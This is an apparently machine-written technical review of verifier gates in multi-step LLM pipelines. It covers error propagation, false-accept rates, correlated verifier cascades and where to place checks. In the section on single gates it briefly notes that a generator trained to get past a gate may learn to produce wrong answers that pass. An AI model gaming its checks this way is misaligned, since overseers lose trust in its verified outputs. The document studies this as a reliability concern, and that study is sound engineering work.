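# Where to place verifier gates in multi-step LLM pipelines: error propagation, evidence, cost and delay

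## Multi-step pipelines, how errors spread through them, and what a gate does

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text. Many systems built on LLMs divide a task into steps, give each step to a model call or an ordinary program, and feed the output of one step into the next. Such a system is a pipeline, and each step is a stage. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how engineers design these systems, describes them as graphs whose nodes are model calls, document searches, code runs or checks, and whose edges show which node needs the output of which. Some pipelines follow a fixed plan, while in others a model, usually called an agent, picks the next action as the work goes on.

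A stage normally treats its input as correct, so it builds on any mistakes from the stage before it. This is called error propagation. A verifier is anything that judges an output. A gate is a verifier placed in the pipeline that can pass an output, reject it, correct it or send it back. Every gate costs money, adds delay and is sometimes wrong, so placement matters.

### One wrong number

Take a system that answers questions about tables, and give it this one, with sales in thousands of dollars:

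| Store | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 120 |
| Centre | 80 | 90 |
| South | 70 | 70 |
| All stores | | 280 |

Somebody added the last row in 2024 and left the 2023 cell empty. The question is what percentage the chain's sales grew by, and the right answer is 12% (from 250 to 280).

The first stage has a model write five short Python programs and runs them. Three of the programs add up every row in each column, including the total row. They get 250 and 560, which gives growth of 124%. The other two leave out the total row and get 12%. The second stage selects one program, here by majority vote, so its result is 124%. The third stage receives the question and this result but not the table, and writes: "Sales more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, rising by 124%."

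The programs ran without crashing, and the model that wrote them may not have had the information it needed. In the format that *Asking but Missing* (2026) examines, a model receives the question, some background knowledge, and the table's column names, data types and a few sample values. When that input leaves open a choice that can change the result, the model picks an option without saying so, which the paper calls an implicit assumption. Whether to count the last row is such a choice if no sample value shows that the row is a total. A program can also run without crashing despite the other errors that *Beyond Linearization* (2026) names in program-based systems: using the wrong column, applying the wrong filter, or losing information by filtering or aggregating too early.

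Real systems have a similar structure. *ExpliCIT-QA* (2025) describes a pipeline that reads a table from an image, has a model write Python code and runs it. If the code raises an error, the model gets the error message and tries again, within a limit of three tries. This loop responds only to code errors, so it would not correct the 124%. The system in *Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering* (2026) produces two candidate answers, one from a generated program and one from a model that reasons about the table in words, and a small selector chooses between them. It reached 84.3% accuracy on WikiTQ, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia tables.

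A wrong number also changes form as it passes from stage to stage. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes a case from a four-stage pipeline for financial analysis. The first stage reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The second calculates a rise of 8.3% from the wrong figure, the third describes "significant cost headwinds", and the fourth, a reviewing stage without access to the source documents, approves the text as well reasoned. The error is harder to untangle in the final text than in the first stage's output, where anyone with the company's filing could have refuted it in seconds.

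### Compounding, and why real pipelines depart from it

Suppose that each stage of the table system, tested on its own with correct input, does its job 90%, 85% and 95% of the time. For the first stage, that means producing at least one right program. If the errors are independent and nothing ever repairs them, the share of right final answers is

0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95 = 72.7%.

Out of 1,000 questions, 100 fail because no correct program is generated, 135 because the selector picks a wrong program over a correct one, and 38 at the writing stage. That makes 273 wrong answers, even though each stage succeeds at least 85% of the time on the questions that reach it. Errors accumulate further in longer chains. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) calculates that ten items, each with a 90% chance of being right, are all right only about 35% of the time.

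*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical treatment of how unreliable problem-solvers combine, gives bounds on end-to-end accuracy that hold even when the stages' errors aren't independent. If the end result is right only when every stage is right, the three rates above allow an accuracy of 70% to 85%. It is 70% if no two stages fail on the same question, because the error rates then add up to 30%, and 85% if every failure falls on a question that the weakest stage also gets wrong. With the stage rates held fixed, accuracy is higher when errors cluster on the same hard questions, because more of the other questions are left free of errors. *Toward Epistemic Stability* instead lists clustered errors as a reason the true figure might lie below the product of the stage rates.

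The assumption that nothing repairs an error is the less reliable one. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) studied 1,828 recorded runs of multi-agent systems, in which a model labelled the mistakes and people audited a sample of the labels. Of the successful runs, 54.3% contained at least one local error. Among the 1,930 errors whose labels showed what happened to them, the systems absorbed or repaired 72.2%, and the other 27.8% spread. Most of the errors in the collection occurred in runs that eventually failed, so "absorbed" here means only that the system recovered locally, even if its final answer was wrong. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower rate for agents that operate websites and desktop programs, which recovered unaided from 725 of 1,403 errors. These agents get a new screen after each click, and it often shows that something went wrong.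 The writing stage in the table example gets no feedback, so neither figure applies to it.

Errors also depend on one another, which the product ignores. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, gave models a question and the evidence needed to answer it, and compared their answers with and without a message from an earlier model. In 2,667 cases the receiving model could answer correctly by itself. The message made 297 of those answers (11.1%) wrong, and the share was 32% in the worst combination of model and benchmark. The team audited 82 of these wrong answers and found that 77 repeated the specific wrong answer in the message. A later stage with good evidence is therefore a poor substitute for an independent check. Messages did help when the receiving model would otherwise have failed, so isolating the stages is not a solution either.

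In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the error after a step as the error before it multiplied by some factor, plus any new error the step adds. Old errors shrink if the factor is below one and can grow if it is above one. They offer this as a way of thinking and did not measure the factor in any system. New error can also be unevenly spread within a single long text. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), a small number of key words carry most of the risk and context determines the rest, so reliability falls much more slowly with length than a constant error rate would imply.

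### Kinds of verifier

Five kinds of verifier recur in the literature, and they would treat the 124% quite differently.

- A program or test applies a fixed rule, costs next to nothing and gives the same verdict every time. *VReAct* (2026), a design for checking agents, adds the catch: such a check passes anything that is wrong in a way the rule does not express. "The code ran without an error" passes the 124%, whereas "no row labelled as a total may enter a sum" stops it.
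- A model as judge reads the output and answers a question about it, sometimes after several models have debated the matter. With the table in view, a judge might well flag the total row. With only the finished sentence, it has little to go on.
- In self-critique the model that produced the output reviews it. This needs no second system, but a model that overlooked the total row once may overlook it again, and *VReAct* cites findings that self-checking without outside feedback lowers accuracy.
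- Agreement among samples means drawing several answers and trusting the most common one. In the example this is exactly what went wrong, since three of the five programs shared a mistake.
- A trained scorer is a model trained to give an answer, or each step towards it, a number for quality. A threshold turns the number into a verdict.

Programs are best at catching errors that are obvious in the data but don't show in the prose. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) gives the example of a faulty join that pairs every row of one table with every row of another. The result is a valid table with plausible column names, but a rule that counts rows catches the error immediately.

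Two rates describe how good a verifier is. The false-accept rate, α, is the share of wrong outputs that it passes. The true-accept rate, β, is the share of correct outputs that it passes, so 1 − β is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. In the table system, the selector outputs a right program for 765 of 1,000 questions and a wrong one for the other 235. A gate after the selector with α = 0.20 and β = 0.95 passes 47 of the wrong programs and rejects 38 of the right ones.

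A gate has to be judged on both rates, because one that rejects everything has a perfect α of zero and one that accepts everything has a perfect β of one. *Bounded Loops* (2026) considers the gate that accepts everything the worse of the two because it certifies broken work as done. (That paper uses β for the false-reject rate instead.) In the model of *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), α varies from case to case even for the same verifier, and it comes close to one for errors that the generator tends to make and the verifier tends to miss. A judge built on the same model that wrote the three faulty programs could easily miss such errors. The ratio β/α determines how much a gate can improve the odds of a right answer, so a high α on these errors limits what the gate can do.

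### What happens after a rejection

A gate that rejects an output can do four things: have the stage try again, correct the output itself, pass it on with a warning, or abstain, which means that the system gives no answer. Guardrails AI, a software library for validating model outputs, offers versions of all four. It can ask the model again up to a set number of times, substitute a corrected value, log the failure and return the output unchanged, or return nothing. It also has a combined action that applies a fix, validates the result, and asks the model again only if that validation fails. Aksu's mathematical gate combines retrying with abstention. It draws new candidates until one passes, but abstains after a set number of rejections.

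The choice among these actions can matter as much as the verifier. When Gong and colleagues tested warnings on a receiving model, a warning that gave the error's exact location helped most, a general warning helped less, and one that pointed to the wrong place did not help. Removing the earlier message recovered some answers when the message was wrong but lowered accuracy by 20.7 to 25.4 percentage points when it was right, so a gate that deletes what it suspects needs good precision. Corrections can also get lost. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, the gates attached a correction to each wrong figure they caught, but in 87 of 266 cases the next stage dropped the wrong figure without inserting the correct one.

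Precise feedback has also worked well in other studies. In an experiment in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), fixed checks combined with feedback that located the fault raised task success from 52% to 73% over 120 runs and broke no run that was already correct. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026), a computer algebra system checks each mathematical step as the model writes it. After a failed check, the model receives a description of the mistake and continues from the same spot.

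### What a good place for a gate depends on

Four quantities decide whether a gate is worth having at a given point, and they often point to different places.

How often the stage errs is the easiest to measure. In the table system the selector is the weakest stage, at 15%.

A stage's influence is how much the end result worsens when that stage's output is wrong. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a system for placing verifiers, estimates influence by corrupting one stage at a time, running the rest of the pipeline and averaging the loss in final accuracy. In the workflows tested, the last stages had the most influence, followed by the first. The middle stages had the least, because later stages could often correct their errors. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stage's sensitivity to bad input only partly determines its effect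 on the end result, which also depends on where the stage's output goes and how other stages combine it.

Detectability is the chance that a verifier at a given point recognises the error, and it can change considerably along the pipeline. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to flag suspicious claims after each stage without access to the sources. It found 72.0% of them after the first stage and 50.9% after the fourth. A stronger model found 87.0% after the first stage, so detectability also depends on the model doing the checking. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) explains that the first step a verifier rejects may only be where the consequences of an earlier error become visible. Retrying from that step would then leave the cause in place.

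The last quantity is whether anything at that point can repair the error. Just after the selection, the two correct programs are still in the pool, so a second choice might find one. After the writing stage, only a sentence and a number remain. For the 100 questions in 1,000 where no candidate was right, only new candidates can help.

As a rough guide, the four factors multiply. The selector passes over a correct program on 135 questions in 1,000. A gate with α = 0.20 catches 108 of these. If the second choice is right half the time, the gate saves 54 answers, minus any it spoils by wrongly rejecting 38 correct programs. A gate at the end would check the sentence against the selected number. Every writing error reaches the final answer and is easy to spot, but only 38 of the 273 failures arise in the writing. This gate would pass "rising by 124%" because that figure matches the selected number.

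Designers rarely know all four quantities, so they fall back on simpler rules, and the rules conflict:

- Check early, before later stages turn a checkable fact into something harder to check, as Singh and Pawar recommend.
- Check last, because no later stage can repair an error in the final output (Ro and colleagues give the last stage first claim on a limited budget and the first stage second).
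- Space the checks evenly, so that no error travels far before it meets one.
- Check everywhere, as Elimelech and colleagues do wherever code can test a step, and as *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) does by voting on single steps.
- Check only where a score signals doubt, for instance the prediction that Duan and colleagues use to tell whether an agent will recover without help.

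Yue and colleagues add that the cost of each stage matters in all of these cases. They suggest running unit tests on a candidate program before any expensive debugging starts, and they advise against using a costly judge after every minor retrieval or formatting step.

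## Theory: what one gate or several can do to the error rate

In a simple mathematical model of a gate, a generator produces an answer, a verifier accepts or rejects it, and the system returns only accepted answers. Aksu worked out how much the gate improves the odds that an accepted answer is right. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, a note by the independent researcher Jiangang Han, shows how much of that improvement disappears when several gates miss the same errors.

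### One gate

Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A generator that is right 70% of the time has odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1.

Let p be the generator's chance of being right. An output is right and accepted with probability p × β, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p) × α. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, here comes down to dividing the one by the other:

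odds after acceptance = p/(1 − p) × β/α

By Aksu's odds law, the gate multiplies the odds by β/α. The law assumes that the verifier's chance of accepting an output depends only on whether the output is right, so all wrong outputs are equally likely to get through.

Suppose the generator is right 70% of the time and the gate has β = 0.95 and α = 0.30. Of 1,000 outputs, 700 are right, and the gate accepts 665 of them. It also accepts 90 of the 300 wrong ones. Of the 755 accepted outputs, 88% are right, so the error rate falls from 30% to 12%. Each attempt has a 75.5% chance of acceptance, so the system needs 1/0.755, or about 1.3, attempts on average per accepted answer. If it gives up after three rejections, it answers 98.5% of the time.

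Here, lowering α can improve accuracy more than raising β. Halving α to 0.15 would bring accuracy to 94%, while raising β to 1 would bring it only to 89%. Halving both α and β would leave accuracy at 88% but double the number of attempts to about 2.6.

A gate is useless in principle only when β/α equals 1, because its verdict then carries no information. A verifier that accepts 40% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones has a ratio below 1, but a designer who knows this can swap the verdicts and keep the outputs it rejects, which have 1.5 times the original odds of being right.

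### Retries, and questions the generator cannot answer

The calculation above gives every attempt the same 70% chance. Real questions differ in difficulty, and this changes what retries do. In an extreme case, the generator always gets 70% of questions right and always gets the other 30% wrong. With one attempt per question and no answer after a rejection, 88% of the answers are still right. With up to three attempts, accuracy falls to 78%. With unlimited attempts it falls back to 70%, because every question the generator gets wrong eventually yields a wrong answer that the gate accepts. A limit on retries therefore protects accuracy as well as controlling cost.

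Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, handles this by giving each task its own p. If the system draws N candidates for a task and returns a random accepted one, its chance of success is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = pβ and s = pβ + (1 − p)α.

a/s is the accuracy among accepted outputs, as given by the odds law. More candidates bring the system closer to this limit but never past it, and the limit is zero on a task with p = 0. Problems can vary widely in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024, has an average success rate of 27% per try on a set of 128 competition maths problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer on 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

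A gate can also raise accuracy among accepted answers while lowering the number of tasks solved. Iyengar shows this with software-repair agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues. When the system had only one attempt per issue, filtering it through an LLM verifier cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct repairs and the system had no other attempt to use instead.

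Training that rewards a generator for getting past the gate can raise the false-accept rate, because the generator may learn to produce the wrong answers that pass. Aksu therefore replaces α with the highest false-accept rate that any generator could reach. If that rate equals β, the gate adds nothing, however well it did on ordinary errors. Learned scorers are often vulnerable to this problem, but a sound proof checker is not, because it rejects any invalid proof regardless of how it was produced.

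### Several independent gates

Suppose that an answer must pass k gates and that their errors are independent once we know whether the answer is right. Passing each gate multiplies the odds that the answer is right by β/α, so passing all k multiplies them by (β/α)^k. With the generator and gate from the worked example, two gates give 95.9% accuracy, three give 98.7% and four give 99.6%.

On a logarithmic scale, every gate adds the same amount, ln(β/α). The number of gates needed to bring the error rate down to δ is therefore

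k ≥ [ln((1 − δ)/δ) − ln(p/(1 − p))] / ln(β/α).

In the example, 99% accuracy takes four gates and 99.9% takes six. Each further tenfold cut in errors takes about two more gates, which makes checking look attractive in theory. For a generator that is right 55% of the time and gates with β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, Aksu calculates that five gates reach 99.9% with a few dozen calls. Majority voting among the generator's own answers would need about 1,400 samples, even if their errors were independent.

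The calls per gate rise as gates accumulate, since a right answer has to pass all of them and the system starts again after each rejection. Aksu (2026), in *Maestro Order*, simulated this for a generator that is right 55% of the time and gates with a ratio of 6:

| Gates | Accuracy | Average calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 88.0% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 97.8% | 7.4 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 11.7 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 17.3 |

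The first gate adds 2.8 calls and the fourth adds 5.6. The simulation used no language model and drew each verifier's errors independently, so it confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test whether real gates behave this way.

Doctors use the same law for screening tests, where β is the test's sensitivity and α is one minus its specificity. If a disease affects 5% of patients and a test's β/α ratio is 9, a patient needs three positive results in a row before the diagnosis is at least 95% certain, by the formula in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* (Balayla, 2022). The paper warns that repeating one test under the same conditions may not give independent results, and recommends a different test for the second round where one exists. LLM gates have the same problem, most obviously in self-critique.

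### Why each added gate brings less

Suppose half of 1,000 wrong answers have obvious errors and half have subtle ones. A gate accepts 10% of the obvious errors and 50% of the subtle ones, so its average α is 0.30. The first gate accepts 50 obvious and 250 subtle errors, 300 in all. A second gate with the same weaknesses accepts 5 obvious and 125 subtle errors, or 130 in all, where the odds law would give 90. After a third such gate, 63 errors remain instead of 27, and nearly all of them are subtle.

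The first gate removes most of the easy errors, so the second gate, though no worse, gets a harder set. Han calls this a survivorship effect and builds the whole theory on it.

In Han's model α varies between wrong answers, as noted earlier, but all gates of one family share the same α for a given answer. The share of errors that pass k gates is then the average of α^k over all errors, which mathematicians call the k-th moment of α and Han writes as m_k. If the gates never reject a right answer (β = 1), then

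odds after k gates = p/(1 − p) × 1/m_k.

When all errors have the same α, m_k equals α^k and the odds law holds. When α varies between errors, the odds law is still exact for one gate but too optimistic for more than one, because the average of α^k is larger than the average α raised to the power k, so more errors get through than the law predicts. In the example, m_2 is 0.13, while the square of the average α is 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of α.

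Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) assigned each input a difficulty, the share of all possible programs that would fail on it. They proved that independently written programs fail independently only if the difficulty is the same for practically every input. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) expressed the chance that two programs both fail as the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. In their made-up example, a random program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.003% of inputs, but in the example they both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as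 many.

Failures are also correlated when AI writes the programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, ran 48 agent-written versions of one program on a million inputs and found 429 inputs on which at least two versions failed, against 115 expected under independence. Majority voting among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

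### How large the difference can be

The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer measures how strongly the gates tend to make the same mistakes. It equals the variance of α divided by ᾱ(1 − ᾱ), where ᾱ is the average of α. It is 0 when all wrong answers are equally hard to catch and 1 when each wrong answer either always passes or never does.

For a numerical comparison, Han assumes that half of the generator's answers are right, that the average α is 0.3 and that the correlation is 0.3. The values of α follow a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters a = 0.7 and b ≈ 1.63. The last column of the table, calculated from this distribution, gives the share of the remaining errors that each gate lets through.

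| Gates | Accuracy if independent | Accuracy at correlation 0.3 | Remaining errors that the last gate accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

The independence formula understates the error rate by a factor of 20 at five gates and about 3,000 at ten. The tenth gate catches only 14% of the errors that reach it, although the same verifier catches 70% when it comes first.

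In a long chain of independent gates, each gate cuts the error rate by a constant factor. Under Han's beta distribution, the error rate falls much more slowly, roughly as k^(−b) for k gates. With b = 1.63, doubling the number of gates in a long chain leaves about a third of the errors.

These results are synthetic. Han chose the distribution and calculated the consequences, and the correlation of 0.3 was not measured on a real verifier. Any spread in α makes later gates weaker, but how much weaker depends on the distribution.

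### Errors that no gate in the family catches

Some errors may have α = 1, meaning every gate always accepts them. If they make up a share w of all wrong answers, m_k can never fall below w, and the odds can never improve by more than a factor of 1/w. With w = 10%, that limit is tenfold, however many gates are used. Accuracy then stays below 90.9% for a generator that is right half the time and below 95.9% for one that is right 70% of the time.

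Aksu derives a related limit from information theory. If all verifiers work from the same evidence, no combination of their verdicts can beat the best possible decision from that evidence. In the table system, ten judges that see only the final sentence are therefore no more able than one to notice the total row.

Both results suggest that changing the kind of check is better than repeating it. Han recommends a verifier from another model family, a different source of evidence, or a tool that runs the answer. This lowers the ceiling's w if the new check catches errors that the old ones always accept, but a new model that misses the same errors would leave w unchanged.

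### When more gates make the result worse

So far the gates have accepted every right answer. Real ones reject some, such as correct code in an unusual style, and they may do so repeatedly. Han therefore lets β vary between right answers too. The odds after k gates become

p/(1 − p) × (average of β^k)/(average of α^k).

Han's example keeps the errors from the table above and adds a verifier that accepts right answers 67% of the time on average. The verifier's average ratio β/α is 2.2, so under the odds law accuracy would rise towards 100% as gates are added. In the correlated model, accuracy rises from 69.0% at one gate to 78.7% at five, then falls to 75.1% at ten and 62.3% at twenty.

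The share of accepted answers that are right peaks after the fifth gate because every later gate accepts a larger fraction of wrong answers than of right ones. The fifth gate accepts 75% of the right answers that reach it and 74% of the wrong ones, so it still helps slightly. The sixth accepts 76% of the right ones and 78% of the wrong ones. By then, the remaining errors are the ones this verifier hardly ever catches, while it still rejects right answers. Even at the peak, only 181 of 1,000 right answers pass all five gates.

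The extremes of the two distributions determine whether a long chain eventually helps or harms accuracy. If right answers that almost always pass are rarer than errors that almost always pass, accuracy eventually falls, even when the average ratio is well above 1. With a good verifier, the fall may start too late to matter. With the same errors and a constant β of 0.95, it starts only after 31 gates.

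If every new attempt has the same chance of being right, retries increase the number of questions that get an answer but don't make the accepted answers more accurate. Accepted answers follow the same odds formula with or without retries, and that formula contains β. A gate that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones makes the accepted answers less accurate than the generated ones in every round. Han suggests that a system that can generate new answers mostly escapes this problem because a false rejection then adds delay without reducing accuracy, but that seems too hopeful.

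### Voting among verdicts

A gate can accept an answer when a majority of verdicts are positive, rather than requiring all of them to be. A single wrong verdict then no longer rejects a right answer, but correlated errors limit this method too. Iyengar derives that, when the system can draw many candidates, a majority of k verdicts is worse than one verdict exactly when voting increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. This happens when most judges accept most of the wrong answers, because a majority vote then makes a likely false acceptance almost certain.

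Iyengar tested the condition on recorded verdicts from eight LLM judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, going from one call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and that of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance rose by a larger factor for wrong answers (1.052 against 1.026), and the share of problems solved changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same judges and voting rule accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single call and 7% more right ones. The share solved rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates per question and by 4.8 points with 64. Real verdicts are better evidence than any simulation, but these come from a test of majority voting, not of the all-must-accept rule in Han's model.

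Averaging scores from one verifier has the same limit. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), using sixteen evaluations instead of one raised the verifier's accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, and most of the gain came from the earlier ones. Averaging removes random variation between evaluations but not a bias they all share.

### How many gates are worth paying for

A designer who knows the value of a right answer, U, and the cost of a gate, c, can look for the number of gates that maximises U × accuracy − c × k. If gates are independent, the best number grows only with the logarithm of U/c, roughly as ln(U/c)/ln(1/ᾱ). With correlated gates, Han finds that it grows as a power of U/c:

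k ≈ (Uκb/c)^(1/(b + 1))

Here b is the exponent from the beta distribution, and κ is a constant that depends on the distribution and the generator's accuracy (about 0.92 in the example).

Correlation between gates can raise or lower the optimal number of gates. If a right answer is worth 1,000 times the cost of a gate, the figures in the comparison table give an optimum of 6 independent gates or 15 correlated ones. The correlated chain needs more because enough errors remain after the sixth gate to justify adding others. If a right answer is worth only 10 times the cost of a gate, the optimum is two independent gates but only one correlated gate, because a second correlated gate would remove too few errors to justify its cost. The formula leaves out the cost of generating new answers after rejections, and it fails when there is a ceiling or when gates reject correct answers. Using it to justify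 15 copies of one judge would also mean relying on the part of the model that is hardest to verify.

Aksu's rule doesn't require a formula for the whole chain. At each point, the designer adds whatever raises the log-odds most per unit of cost, and stops when no option exceeds a set rate of gain. In the simulation from *Maestro Order*, the first gate adds 0.64 per call, while extra votes among the generator's answers add 0.05. The rule also suits correlated gates if the designer measures each new gate's gain on the errors that got past the earlier ones, because using the gate's average α would overstate that gain.

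### Estimating the correlation from two verdicts

Two verdicts per error are enough to estimate the correlation. The procedure needs a set of tasks with known answers, and Han describes it as follows:

1. Run the generator and collect its wrong answers.
2. Ask the verifier about each wrong answer twice, with enough randomness in its sampling that the verdicts can differ.
3. Calculate m_1, the share of all verdicts that accept, and m_2, the share of wrong answers that both verdicts accept.
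4. The correlation is (m_2 − m_1²)/(m_1(1 − m_1)).

Suppose that 1,000 wrong answers are each checked twice, that 30% of the verdicts are acceptances, and that 153 answers pass both checks. If the two verdicts were independent, we would expect 90 to pass both. The correlation between the verdicts is (0.153 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.30, which is the value used in the comparison table.

The verifier has to be tested on the generator's own errors, because it may easily catch mistakes that a researcher planted and still accept the ones this generator tends to make.

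Han tested the method on 4,000 simulated errors with a true correlation of 0.30. Two verdicts per error gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more came very close to the true value. A model fitted to eight verdicts per error predicted 95.4% accuracy with five gates, and the true figure was 95.3%. Accuracy with unlimited gates is much harder to estimate. Han compared a simulated verifier that always accepts 10% of errors with one that accepts the same errors 97% of the time. Unlimited gates would bring the first to 91% accuracy and the second to 100%, but the two looked almost identical with five verdicts per error, and it took 50 to tell them apart.

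Without such data, a designer can at least calculate a range of accuracies by assuming low, moderate and high correlations, as *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* recommends for repeated medical tests. With Han's other figures unchanged, five gates give 98.9% accuracy at a correlation of 0.1, 95.3% at 0.3 and 90.4% at 0.5. The independence formula gives 99.8%.

### What the models assume

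Han's model reduces everything the gates have in common to one number per answer and treats their verdicts as independent given that number. This fits repeated calls to one verifier well and similar models from one family less well. A chain that combines a test suite with an LLM judge needs a separate α for each. The model uses the beta distribution for convenience, because it makes the formulas exact. Both the slow decline of errors and the eventual harm depend on how many answers lie close to α = 1 or β = 1, where data are scarcest. Han says measurements on real pairs of generators and verifiers are still in progress.

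For pipelines, the most important assumption is that all gates judge the same finished answer, which is false when the gates follow different stages. In the table system, a gate after the selector judges a program, and a gate at the end judges a sentence. The ratios of the two gates can't simply be multiplied, because the writing stage adds errors after the first gate has run. If the final gate only compares the sentence with the selected number, its α for a wrongly selected program is 1, however low its α is for writing errors.

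## Theory: where to put a limited number of checks

A designer can apply the single-gate formulas to a whole pipeline only after deciding which work the gate judges and which stages run again after a rejection. The table system from the first section shows how much these choices matter. Its three stages generate programs, select one and write the sentence, with success rates of 90%, 85% and 95%. Suppose the budget allows one gate, with β = 0.95 and α = 0.30. Each stage run and each check costs 1 unit, and retries are unlimited.

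### One gate in the three-stage pipeline

A gate on a single stage checks only what that stage did with its input, and if the gate rejects the output, only that stage runs again. As before, the odds law gives the accuracy of the accepted outputs, and the average number of attempts is 1 divided by the share of outputs the gate accepts. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, a theory of what agent systems cost to run, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove both results for each step of a chain.

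Suppose the gate checks the selector. Of 1,000 selections, 850 are right and 150 are wrong. The gate accepts 807.5 of the right ones and 45 of the wrong ones, so 94.7% of accepted selections are right. Final accuracy becomes 0.90 × 0.947 × 0.95 = 81.0%. Each attempt uses 2 units (one run and one check), and the selector needs 1/0.8525 attempts on average, or 2.35 units. The other two stages add 2 units.

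A gate on the whole result checks the finished answer against the question and the table, and a rejection restarts all three stages. Of 1,000 answers, the gate accepts 690 of the 727 that are right and 82 of the 273 that are wrong, so 89.4% of accepted answers are right. Each attempt uses 4 units, and the system needs 1.29 attempts on average.

| What the gate judges | Final accuracy | Cost per answer |
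|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no gate) | 72.7% | 3.0 |
| Stage 1 only | 78.0% | 4.3 |
| Stage 2 only | 81.0% | 4.3 |
| Stage 3 only | 75.2% | 4.2 |
| Stages 1 and 2 together | 86.6% | 4.8 |
| The whole result | 89.4% | 5.2 |

Among the single stages, the weakest gains most from the gate. This rule works here because the final answer is right only if all three stages are right, so every stage has the same influence on it.

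The scope of a gate matters more than its position. Two gates follow the selector and check the same program. The narrower one checks only whether the selector chose well from the candidates it had, while the wider one checks whether the program is right for the table and sends the work back to the generator if it isn't. The wider check adds 5.6 points of accuracy for about 0.4 units. The difference is larger at the end of the pipeline, where the least and most useful gates in the table share the same position. The least useful is the stage 3 gate, which only compares the sentence with the selected number.

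The narrow gates in this example still do worse when cost is taken into account. The stage 2 gate raises accuracy by 6.2 points per extra unit of cost, compared with 7.7 for the gate on the whole result and 7.9 for the gate on stages 1 and 2 together. Putting a separate gate on every stage gives 90.0% accuracy but costs 6.8 units.

### When the final gate loses its lead

These calculations assume that the final gate has the same α as the others, which favors the final gate. Its accuracy is 0.690/(0.690 + 0.273α), which falls to 81.0%, the accuracy of the stage 2 gate, when α reaches 0.59. At α = 0.70 the final gate achieves only 78.3% and costs 4.5 units, so it is less accurate and more expensive than the stage 2 gate on the selector.

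An α of 0.59 at the end may be too high. The detection rates that Singh and Pawar measured for GPT-4o without sources correspond to an α of 0.28 after the first stage and 0.49 after the fourth. With α = 0.49, the final gate would reach 83.8% and still be ahead, but by less than three points. A slightly weaker judge or a slightly longer pipeline could reverse the order.

The final gate also needs to be able to restart the pipeline. In Singh and Pawar's comparison, 58.4% of planted errors remained when a check at the end could report errors but not correct them, compared with 60.7% with no check and 16.2% with gates at every handoff.

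Even unlimited retries also don't help with questions the system always gets wrong, so the figures in the table are upper estimates for any system that fails because questions are hard rather than by chance.

Longer pipelines weaken the case for a single final gate, even if its α does not rise. With twenty stages that are each right 95% of the time, a final gate raises accuracy from 36% to 64% and costs 39 units. Twenty gates, one per stage, raise it to 72% and cost 44 units. A single gate can multiply the odds of a correct result by β/α only once, and each rejection discards twenty stages of work. Ro and colleagues argue against checking only the last node for a similar reason, and against checking every node because the overhead is too high. Between these extremes, a designer has to decide how many checks to use and how far apart to place them.

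### Weighing a check against the errors it removes

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, treat a check as a purchase. Theirs is a mean-field model, which tracks the average share of wrong outputs instead of following each output separately. At each step a new error arises with probability g. If the input was already wrong, a check catches this with probability ρ, and otherwise the error passes on. The share of wrong outputs m then changes from one step to the next as

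m(next) = g + (1 − g)(1 − ρ) × m.

With g = 0.1 and no checks, 41% of outputs are wrong after 5 steps and 93% after 25. Any constant check makes the error rate level off, at 36% with ρ = 0.2 and at 16% with ρ = 0.6. The error rate cannot fall below g, because the check examines a step's input and cannot repair an error the step then makes.

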